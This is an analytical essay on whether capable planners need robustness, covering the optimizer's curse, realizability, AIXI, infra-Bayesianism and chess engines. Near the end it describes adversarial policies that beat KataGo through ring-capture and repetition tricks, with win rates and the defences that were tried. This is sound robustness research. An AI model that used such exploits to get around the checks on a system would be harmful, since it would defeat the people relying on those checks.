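Premise 1 of Ngo's claim is that a good enough planner no longer needs robustness. Premise 3 is that a weaker agent does better if subagents with different ontologies all contribute to its decisions. Both premises depend on what can go wrong when a planner compares plans. Its estimates may contain random errors, all its hypotheses may be false, or an opponent may be looking for plans it overrates. A planner that knows the size of its random errors can correct for them by itself. False hypotheses and opponents are harder to handle because they undermine the planner's knowledge of its own errors.

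### Random errors in the estimates

Suppose the shipping company's AI is choosing between ten equally good plans. Its estimate of each plan's profit is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1 million. But the AI picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one that it has overrated. The highest of ten such errors is about 1.5 million on average, so the AI will earn, on average, about that much less than it expects. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

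The disappointment grows with the number of plans. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about 2 for thirty. A planner that searches more widely without becoming more accurate will be more disappointed. The effect is smaller when some plans really are much better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three evenly spaced options, here in standard deviations of the error:

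| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to the estimates themselves. Before evaluating a plan, the planner has some expectation of how good such plans usually are. Its best guess afterwards is a weighted average of this expectation and the new estimate. If the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve, the estimate gets the weight

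$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the standard deviation of the planner's errors and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is that of the plans' true values. If the errors are half as large as the real differences between plans, α is 0.8. If such plans gain nothing on average and one of them appears to gain 250,000, the planner should expect 200,000. A planner that has the right standard deviations is not disappointed on average, however many plans it compares, so it needs no separate safeguard against its own optimism.

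*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026) tests this remedy in a simulation of thirty charities. The charities' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 lives for the other half, which are more speculative. An evaluator who picks the highest estimate chooses a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of these choices are wrong. Ignoring all the speculative charities saves nearly twice as many lives, and adjusting every estimate with the formula saves even more. The formula gives speculative estimates a weight of 0.2 and ordinary ones 0.8, so a speculative charity has to look four times as good as an ordinary one to win.

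The shipping company's forty-step scheme resembles the speculative charities because each step is another chance to make a mistake. The company would do better to follow a rule of thumb against convoluted schemes than to take every estimate at face value, but it would do better still to discount each estimate by the right amount.

### A subagent that distrusts clever plans

We can calculate how much say a subagent with rules of thumb should have when, as in Ngo's example, it distrusts a clever plan that it can't fault. Suppose it and the planning subagent both estimate how much the forty-step scheme would gain over ordinary business. The planner estimates a gain of 1 million and the heuristic subagent a loss of 2 million. Their errors are independent, the heuristic's error has a standard deviation of 1 million, and the planner's is σ million. The most accurate combination of the two estimates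 gives the heuristic a weight of

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}$$

| Planner's error | Weight of the heuristic | Combined estimate | Error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 million | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 20% | +0.4 million | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 1% | +0.97 million | 0.10 |

When the planner and the heuristic are equally accurate, the heuristic stops the scheme, and listening to it reduces the error by 29%. When the planner is ten times as accurate, the heuristic has almost no influence and the company loses almost nothing by ignoring it, even though the heuristic is no worse than before. This supports premise 1.

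The model also shows that robustness loses its value gradually. A planner with half the heuristic's error is still far from perfect, but the heuristic already gets only a fifth of the weight. For premise 3 to remain true up to and beyond superintelligence, planners must gain accuracy slowly compared with the heuristics that check them.

Independent errors matter as much as accuracy. If the two subagents learned from the same data, they may make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the heuristic's proper weight reaches zero once the planner's error falls to 0.5. The need for independent errors is the best argument for Ngo's emphasis on different ontologies. The father's pushchair subagent is useful because it uses concepts unrelated to timetables, so it is unlikely to repeat the timetable subagent's mistakes.

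A single Bayesian planner can represent the suspicion that a plan is too good to be true. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a result by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that the option that looks best can predictably be the wrong one if some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose the true gains from plans average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The planner's estimates are normally off by about 0.5 million, but one time in ten its model is broken and its estimates are off by about 10 million. A plan that appears to gain 2 million is then worth about 1.5 million on average. A plan that appears to gain 5 million is worth only about 70,000 on average, because there is a 99.6% chance that the estimate comes from a broken model.

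People do something similar by rule of thumb. A passage quoted in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you* describes "cluster thinking", which limits the weight of any single uncertain argument, however extreme its conclusion, and requires more evidence for stranger conclusions. The passage presents this as a manageable approximation to an ideal way of combining beliefs. On this view, the veto helps agents that can't do the full calculation, as premises 1 and 3 together imply.

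This assumes that the planner knows its own error. If its real error is 1 million but it believes the figure is 0.1 million, it will give the heuristic 1% of the weight instead of 50% and go ahead with the scheme. *The best cause will disappoint you* explains why this error is hard to estimate. Evaluators see only estimates, whose spread mixes real differences with errors, and they can rarely check the results. When they have data good enough to measure their errors, the errors are usually small.

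### When every hypothesis is false

Knowing one's own error is a form of realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false can stay badly wrong however much it observes. Suppose freight rates rise on a random half of days, but the company's AI considers only the hypotheses that they rise on 70% of days or on 30%. After a hundred days, rises will often outnumber falls by ten, which gives the AI odds of about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 70% hypothesis. If falls later lead by ten, it becomes equally sure of the other hypothesis, and it never settles on either.

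While the AI believes the 70% hypothesis, it expects to win 70% of its bets on a rise but wins half. Anyone who compared its past forecasts with the results would soon notice that it is overconfident. The AI can't reach this conclusion by Bayes' rule, because neither of its hypotheses includes that possibility.

Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues for this reason that calibration protects better against the optimiser's curse than Bayesian reasoning does. An agent is calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically moving them up or down. A Bayesian is guaranteed to become calibrated only if one of its hypotheses is true. Even a calibrated agent may go wrong on extreme plans unlike any it has tried, because it can only correct a kind of mistake that it has made often enough to notice.

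*AISC team report* adds that the best-looking actions are usually far from those the designers have good data on. To evaluate such actions, the agent has to rely heavily on its prior beliefs about how far to trust its estimates. A planner is therefore most likely to misjudge its own error on the forty-step schemes it searches hardest to find.

A false model can still be good enough. Newtonian mechanics is false, but engineers can rely on it because they know roughly how large its errors are and can allow for them. In Smith and Winkler's figures, an agent chooses the best option 98% of the time if the options are three standard deviations apart. So Premise 1 can hold without realizability when the planner has a reliable upper limit on its errors and the best plan is far better than the others.

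### Why an agent inside the world may never have a true hypothesis

An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a fully true hypothesis has to describe the agent too. Suppose a program tests a thousand hypotheses by running each for a million steps, which takes a billion steps in total. In general, the only way to find out what such a program will decide is to run it, so a hypothesis limited to a million steps can't exactly describe a world that contains the program. Doubling the program's computing power doesn't help, because the world then contains a program that runs for twice as many steps.

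Other agents cause the same difficulty. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Vanessa Kosoy's research programme on the mathematics of agents, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists such failures of realizability among the main weaknesses of AIXI. Kosoy also points out that computing the best Bayesian plan is intractable in general if some mistakes are irreversible, even when the agent has only a few simple hypotheses. So a physical planner may fall short of the ideal even if one of its hypotheses is true.

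AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it also lacks a true hypothesis about a world that contains it, because its hypotheses are computable and it is not. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare it to someone playing a video game who sees the screen and presses buttons but never suspects that the game is running his brain. They then examine the most direct way of putting AIXI into its world, a variant called joint AIXI that treats its own actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts both with the universal prior.

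Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a simple environment, where each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never learns it permanently. However long it runs, the probability it gives to a correct copy will again fall short of certainty by more than some fixed amount.

This result is limited because it assumes that somebody chooses the actions to make learning as hard as possible. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. Some of the programs behind the universal prior stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter found that if joint AIXI rescales these probabilities to add up to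 1, it learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. They leave open whether this partial repair extends to environments that involve chance.

A more thorough solution is reflective AIXI, which uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to answer questions about how programs behave, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent with this device can have a true hypothesis about a world that contains the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program could approximate the oracle more closely the longer it ran. In their view, its serious limitation is that the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. Kosoy adds that there are many reflective oracles, and that the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had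 coordinated their designs.

These results count against the easiest defence of premise 1, which is that an embedded agent becomes a correct Bayesian just by acquiring more computing power. The world the agent has to model grows as the agent does. A defence of the premise therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that a powerful agent's models become accurate enough for the decisions it faces.

#### Wyeth's change of mind

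Wyeth's series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, began with the thesis that AIXI theory should be a central framework for studying agents. He expected to state AIXI's supposed limitations exactly within that framework, and thought many of them would be fixable or never arise in practice.

In a later reply under *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, he wrote that he was "increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence". He credited arguments by Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel with making him less confident that embedded agents in our universe ever satisfy realizability. He was also impressed by the mathematician Vladimir Vovk's point that Solomonoff's method can combine all its hypotheses into one predictor of the same general kind, which a method with limited running time apparently cannot do. A predictor that combines everything computable within the limit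 needs more time than the limit allows.

Wyeth now regards Bayesian learning, when none of its hypotheses is true, as one of several ways to combine expert advice, though an unusually principled one. He still endorses Bayesian learning where someone can state a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth. This change brings him closer to Ngo's view of Bayesianism, but not to coalitional agency.

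### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, is one way for a single planner to plan without a true hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what the agent might observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. The agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case result over the set.

Suppose the father knows only that his chance of making each connection is between 85% and 95%. The fast train route is then worth between 7.2 and 9.0, and the slow one is worth 7.9. If he considers every chance in this range equally likely, the fast route is worth about 8.1 and he takes it. If he plans for the worst case, he values the fast route at 7.2 and takes the slow one.

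This method can use partial truths. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify only that each percept copies the last action and leave open how the actions arise. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent has no complete description of the world. The worst-case value is a guarantee as long as the real world is in the set. The agent still needs realizability, but in a much weaker form.

If the set is too small, it may leave out the truth, and if it is so large that every plan could end in disaster, all plans have the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a rule for revising such beliefs that keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. In 2023, its analysis of how quickly an agent can learn this way covered only a simple type of repeated choice, and Kosoy listed the extension to general environments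 as future work.

Infra-Bayesianism bears on premise 3 because it provides robustness without subagents. It also weakens a possible test for coalitions, because an AI can violate the independence axiom without having bargaining subagents. A planner that doesn't know which of two people's utilities to serve, and plans for the worst case, will toss a coin to decide who gets a cake that can't be cut, because giving it to either person would leave the other with nothing. The planner therefore violates independence, as a Nash-bargaining coalition does. Kosoy expects Nash bargaining to turn out to be a special case of infra-Bayesianism.

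### Opponents who look for errors

Infra-Bayesian theorists describe worst-case planning as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy. A real opponent creates a similar problem because it selects plans that the planner overrates. Suppose a dishonest broker has a copy of the program that the shipping company's AI uses to evaluate contracts. The broker tries out a thousand equally worthless contracts and offers the AI the one it overrates most. On average, the AI overrates this contract by about 3.2 standard deviations, so its usual correction for random errors will be too weak, even though its errors on ordinary contracts are small and balanced. Opponents have found such blind spots in game-playing programs far stronger than any person and used them to win.

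A second evaluator with different concepts makes the broker's work harder. If the errors follow a bell curve, the AI overrates about one contract in 44 by two standard deviations or more. If the company also requires approval from an equally accurate evaluator whose errors are independent, the broker must find a contract that both overrate by this much, which is about one in 1,900. A broker searching for such errors is a stronger reason for a veto than random noise is, because averaging the two estimates would let one evaluator's large error outweigh the other's low estimate.

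Demski argues that protection against opponents also seems to require randomness. If an AI can search only one of two containers and a smuggler can predict which, it will never find anything. If it tosses a coin to choose, it finds the contraband half the time. The same idea underlies quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the top 1% of an ordinary range of plans instead of taking the highest-rated one. If one plan in a million is a disaster that the agent badly overrates, a maximiser may choose it every time, while a quantiliser has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it in each decision. Demski finds it appealing that a quantiliser can safely optimise harder as it becomes more certain of its goal.

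A planner that could model its opponents perfectly would not need these precautions, except for randomness when an opponent can predict its moves. But opponents may improve as fast as the planner, and each side then has to model someone who is modelling it. If opponents are as good at finding the planner's mistakes as it is at planning, being good at planning in absolute terms isn't enough. Premise 1 is therefore harder to defend when the planner has rivals.

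### Learning new concepts

Ngo's other objection to single planners, as theorists now define them, is that they can't learn new concepts. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* explains part of the background with an example. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "all points on the surface of a sphere are equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, which is ridiculous because it would mean there are no mountains. Ngo concludes that one should judge the spherical model as a whole, as good for astronomy but useless for finding somewhere to ski, rather than give a separate probability to each statement that follows from it.

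The researcher John Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can handle a vague sentence by being uncertain about which of its possible meanings the speaker intends. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, it helps to add a margin of error in metres, not a degree of truth. Ngo replied that vagueness and uncertainty follow different rules. Someone who gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of 80% must give at least 80% to everything that follows from it, including that the Earth has no mountains.

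Wentworth's answer works once the speaker's possible meanings are known, as they usually are in everyday cases. Ngo has since said that he regrets starting the essay with degrees of truth, because his main point was that people reason in models. He now suggests that vagueness arises when the language is still open to change, whether between people or between an agent's subagents. He has not yet made this idea precise, but if he can, it will connect his theory of knowledge to his theory of coalitions.

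The more serious difficulty is explaining where new hypotheses come from. Suppose the father thinks of the pushchair only after the family has missed two connections. To apply Bayes' rule, he needs the probability he gave this explanation beforehand, but he had never considered it. He could have reserved 10% for "something I haven't thought of". But this hypothesis doesn't predict how often the family will miss its train, so he can't use Bayes' rule to work out how much more likely it has become.

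AIXI never faces this situation, because its hypotheses include every computable model. Some of its programs simulate families with pushchairs from the start, and each missed connection increases their share of the probability. A commenter under *Why I'm not a Bayesian* made a related point about Solomonoff induction. Its models are programs, which are strings of 0s and 1s, so a Bayesian can reason about whole models while still using statements that are simply true or false. Ngo's objection therefore applies to bounded agents, which can consider only a small set of hypotheses at a time, but not to AIXI.

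This reply supports premise 2 for beliefs, but it does little to weaken premise 3, which is about bounded agents. AIXI includes no method that such agents could use to find a good concept. If the shortest program that contains the concept of a pushchair is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10³⁰¹ shorter bit strings to try first. A bounded agent needs a way to go almost directly to the useful strings, and neither side has supplied one.

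New concepts also make an agent's goals harder to apply. AIXI avoids this problem because it pursues a reward that it observes, so changing its model of the world doesn't change its goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that agents can also care about things they don't observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An AI that cares about its crew's safety has to identify the crew in every new model it adopts. If a better model describes the ship in different terms, some aspect of safety may have no obvious counterpart in it. Ngo's comparison with merged political factions fits this case well.

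### Several models without rival interests

Wyeth accepts that an agent might want to keep several incompatible models. He doesn't want them to conflict, and he suspects that there are good algorithms for using them together "without paying the price of anarchy". Hedge is one such algorithm for prediction, and it gives more weight to models that have predicted well. If each mistake adds at most 1 to the total loss, a suitable version of Hedge with ten models has a total loss over 1,000 predictions at most about 34 higher than that of the best model. This holds even if all ten models are false and an opponent chooses the outcomes.

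Planning is harder than prediction. After a day's forecasts, the agent can score every model, including those it ignored. After carrying out a plan, it never learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, there is a rich theory of prediction without a true hypothesis, but theorists understand much less about the corresponding problem for agents that act. Wyeth's alternative is therefore well supported as an account of beliefs, but largely unproven as an account of action. Ngo's coalitions have no comparable guarantee for action either.

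Rival interests might still be useful because they give subagents a reason to look for flaws. In a prediction market, a trader can earn money by finding out why the forty-step scheme will fail, while a model in a weighted average only produces forecasts. But a single planner can also look for flaws by assigning computing time to the task, without giving any part of itself a stake in the result. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends spending the most effort on trying to refute the plans that look best, then penalising whatever uncertainty remains.

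Premise 3 is right that merging ontologies can lose something, but keeping them separate can too. The father's pushchair subagent can veto the fast route without understanding timetables. But to find a better plan, he has to combine what he knows about the pushchair with what he knows about timetables. He might then realise that a four-minute change is too short because of the pushchair, and carry the younger child in a sling instead. Two subagents that exchange only estimates and vetoes will probably never find this solution.

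The case for rival interests is strongest when the agent may be wrong about its goal. Suppose the shipping company's AI is 60% sure that it should care only about profit and 40% sure that it should care only about safety. One plan scores 1 for profit and 0 for safety, and another scores 0.5 for both. An agent that maximises the weighted average gives the first plan 0.6 and the second 0.5, so it chooses the first and sacrifices safety completely. Demski warns that an agent can sacrifice its true goal in this way whenever it gives that goal a weight below a half. The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied that the danger is smaller if each candidate goal penalises the loss of anything important very steeply, because the average then penalises it steeply too.

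Subagents for profit and safety that used Nash bargaining would choose the moderate plan, since the product of its scores is 0.25 and the other plan's is 0. Averaging the scores would instead favor the other plan, despite its score of 0 on one goal. But a single planner that prepared for the worst case over both goals would also choose the moderate plan, because its worst score is 0.5 and the other plan's is 0.

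## The Stockfish analogy

Ngo illustrates premise 1 with Stockfish, a program that has dominated computer chess for years. A rule like "don't give away your queen" is useful only to a player who can't work out when it fails. Ngo thinks Stockfish can work this out, and so doesn't need the rule, because it calculates so many lines. Whether he is right depends on how the program calculates and what it does when a calculation reaches no clear result.

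### How Stockfish chooses a move

Like the basic chess program Wyeth gave as a counterexample, Stockfish searches a tree of possible moves and assumes that both sides play their best. It gives the position at the end of each line a score, measured in pawns. The tree soon becomes too big to search in full. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second in 2017, so it would have needed more than three months to check them all.

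Alpha-beta search reduces the work without changing the result. Suppose Stockfish has found a rook move that keeps the game level. It then examines a pawn capture, and the first reply it tries wins a knight for the opponent. It can reject the capture without checking other replies, because a better reply would only make the capture look worse. If the engine always examined the best moves first, it would need to check only about 49 million positions, which takes less than a second.

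Stockfish uses iterative deepening to decide which moves to examine first. It searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each round's ranking to order the moves in the next.

Stockfish also skips lines without proof that they are bad. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes several of its shortcuts. In one, null-move pruning, the engine checks what would happen if the side to move could pass. If that side would still be doing so well that its opponent would have avoided the position, the engine looks no further. This assumes that some legal move is at least as good as passing, which is false in the rare positions where every move does damage. Stockfish uses simple rules to guess which positions these are. It also searches promising lines more deeply than unpromising ones. So even its calculation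 depends on rules of thumb, and without them it couldn't look nearly as far ahead.

#### A queen sacrifice, step by step

Suppose Black has a king in the corner on h8, pawns on g7 and h7, and a rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen on c4, with a clear diagonal to g8. Material is level, it is White's turn, and no other Black piece can interfere.

White can move the queen to g8, next to the king. The king can't capture it because the knight protects that square, so the rook has to. The knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because the king's own rook and pawns occupy all the squares around it.

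A simplified engine that values a queen at nine pawns, a rook at five and a knight at three would score the sacrifice as follows.

| Moves searched | Line | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen to g8 | −7 |
| 2 | Queen to g8, rook takes queen | −7 |
| 3 | Queen to g8, rook takes queen, knight to f7 | Checkmate |

The score is already −7 in the first round because engines follow captures until the position is quiet before scoring it. Here the rook takes the queen, the knight takes the rook and the king takes the knight, so White has given up a queen and a knight for a rook. The first two rounds of search support the rule against giving away the queen, and the third shows that the rule is wrong here. Experienced players know this trick, but Stockfish can find sacrifices whose benefits come much later.

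Ngo has this kind of move in mind, and his explanation of it is correct. But most lines end in an ordinary position with many pieces on the board, not in checkmate, so the engine has to estimate who is better.

Until 2020 Stockfish made this estimate with a formula. Programmers and chess experts chose features such as king safety and pawn structure, gave each a weight, and added them up. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to make the estimate. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on millions of positions that the engine had scored with a moderately deep search. In a test of 60,000 games, the new version scored 63% against the old one. The developers had removed the formula completely by the release of Stockfish 16.1, so the estimate at the end of an unfinished line now comes from a network.

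### Strong play and solved play

Exact answers exist for only a small part of chess. Programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate with a few pieces on the board and recorded whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. These records are called endgame tablebases. The most widely used set, Syzygy, covers all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, while a game starts with 32.

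Chess engines and tournament organisers both use tablebases near the end of a game. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports on the 2024–25 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading competition for chess programs. The organisers ended 34% of the games because a tablebase showed the result. But the games lasted 82 moves on average, so the engines usually had to rely on estimates for dozens of moves before a tablebase could give an exact answer.

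Tests of new versions also show that Stockfish makes mistakes. Developers compare versions in pairs of games that start from the same opening, with the players switching colours for the second game. A perfect player can't lose such a pair. If the opening is winning for White, for example, it wins with White, so it ties the pair even if it loses with Black. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it loses. Each version therefore made mistakes in every pair it lost.

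### Is Stockfish a coalition?

There is some reason to describe Stockfish as a coalition. Its search works with legal moves and its network with learned patterns, which are arguably two ontologies. They can also give conflicting evaluations, as when the network scores a position as lost but the search finds a checkmate.

The case against this description is much stronger. When the network's estimate differs from the result of a deeper search, a fixed rule replaces the estimate with that result. The network can't bargain or exaggerate a score to gain influence. It also has no aim of its own, since the developers trained it to predict what a search would find, and they keep changes that help the whole program win. By Ngo's criterion of situational awareness, Stockfish has no subagents.

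The developers have also moved towards using a single evaluation network. Version 16.1 added a second, smaller network to evaluate clearly decided positions quickly. Version 19 drops it, and the developers say this made the engine stronger in positions that the small network had evaluated badly.

Stockfish's unity is not evidence for or against premise 3, because that premise concerns agents that must invent new concepts, and the rules and pieces of chess never change.

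### The matches against neural engines

Ngo adds that Stockfish's way of playing leaves it vulnerable to neural chess engines. He doesn't elaborate, but the best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates the likely result, and the engine then searches those moves further. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, about 1/900 as many as Stockfish.

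Silver and colleagues played AlphaZero against Stockfish in a 100-game match. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. They also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so Stockfish would probably still have lost if both programs had been given longer.

Critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish. The version used was the 2016 champion, which was no longer the latest. It had 64 processor threads but only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. Each side also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions.

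DeepMind answered most of these criticisms with a match of 1,000 games in 2018. Stockfish had 44 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, AlphaZero had four of Google's specialised AI chips, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Scientific American reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves, although the library helped Stockfish win more games (*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, 2018). Some people still argued that better hardware would have changed the result.

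DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on the same principles. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports Leela's narrow win in a major final that year. Stockfish adopted its own neural network a few months later and has won every TCEC season since. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the recent results.

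| Match | Opponent | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Stockfish's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2017 | AlphaZero | 0, 72, 28 | 36% |
| DeepMind, 2018 | AlphaZero | 6, 839, 155 | 43% |
| TCEC final, June–September 2025 | Leela | 36, 43, 21 | 57.5% |
| TCEC final, January–April 2026 | Reckless | 41, 36, 23 | 59% |

The results are not strictly comparable. TCEC makes the engines start from risky openings because, as Chessdom explains, engines this strong would otherwise draw too often. Some of Stockfish's recent losses may therefore be due to the openings. Leela also runs on different hardware from Stockfish.

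Leela remains competitive. It finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in a shorter TCEC event (Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*). It missed the 2026 final by finishing third in the league stage with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34 (Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*).

So Ngo's remark was true of Stockfish between 2017 and 2020 but was out of date when he made it, because Stockfish was by then partly a neural engine. Its developers trained the networks of Stockfish 18 on more than 100 billion positions that Leela, its rival, had evaluated.

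The history still gives some reason to doubt premise 1. In 2017 Stockfish calculated more lines than any person could, but it lost to a program that calculated far fewer and evaluated positions better. Stockfish's developers solved the problem by improving its evaluation. A planner that searches deeply can be confidently wrong if it misjudges the positions its search reaches.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

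Stockfish's loss to a stronger player shows a lack of strength. A lack of robustness would show up in, for example, losses to players that are otherwise weak. The clearest case comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to control territory and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and plays far better than any human professional.

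In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in these games. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internals. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it easily.

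Wang and colleagues also tested whether deeper search protects KataGo. They measured search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but it wins only 3% of its games against the adversary because it makes a mistake that an amateur wouldn't. About 2,400 times as much search raises its win rate to 28%, but each move then takes more than an hour on a good home computer. More search is therefore a very inefficient way to correct this mistake.

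A human can use the trick without a computer's precision. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a strong KataGo program online. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

#### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The change worked against the original adversary, which eventually lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

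Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developer's own defence, after another year of training. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternately training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of neural network was to blame. They trained new adversaries against all three.

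| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of ring. The differences between the rings hardly matter to a person, but each defended program had learned to handle only the ones it had seen. Another adversary learned an unrelated trick involving a rule against repeating positions. This adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper searches.

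The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the program from the nine-round contest in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so they think training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. They report that another team combined the two types of network and got a program that was more robust but still vulnerable.

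These results support premise 3 in one respect. A second player who saw the ring as an amateur does could have warned KataGo even if it could not follow KataGo's calculations, much as Ngo's heuristic subagent objects to a clever plan. But the second player would need different blind spots, because a committee of programs with the same blind spot could unanimously approve a losing move. The vision transformer and two other strong Go programs all lost some games to the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the common cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that evaluates the board differently.

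Both teams' results show that a program can be far better than people on average and still need protection against its own mistakes. They don't show that Stockfish has a similar weakness, because neither team attacked it, and Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Playing with a handicap

Stockfish's search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply to every move. This assumption is cautious, because a plan that works against the best reply works against any other. When the engine gives odds, meaning it starts with fewer pieces than its opponent, the same caution can make it lose games against people.

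Suppose a chess engine is losing to a human player and has to choose between two moves. The first leaves it four pawns behind, gives the human many easy ways to win, and saves the game 5% of the time. The second leaves it six pawns behind if the human finds the only good reply, but the human misses that reply 40% of the time, and the engine then escapes with a draw. An engine that assumes perfect replies chooses the first move because the deficit is smaller, even though the second is eight times as likely to save the game.

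Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks at random can't lose on average, even to someone who knows the strategy. But against an opponent who plays rock too often, a player wins more by favoring paper.

Leela's developers have built versions that exploit human mistakes. They first tried ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine avoid simple, drawish play against a weaker opponent. This worked poorly when valuable pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network evaluated some positions as though its missing bishops were still on the board. It had learned from normal games, and its evaluations failed in positions unlike those in its training games.

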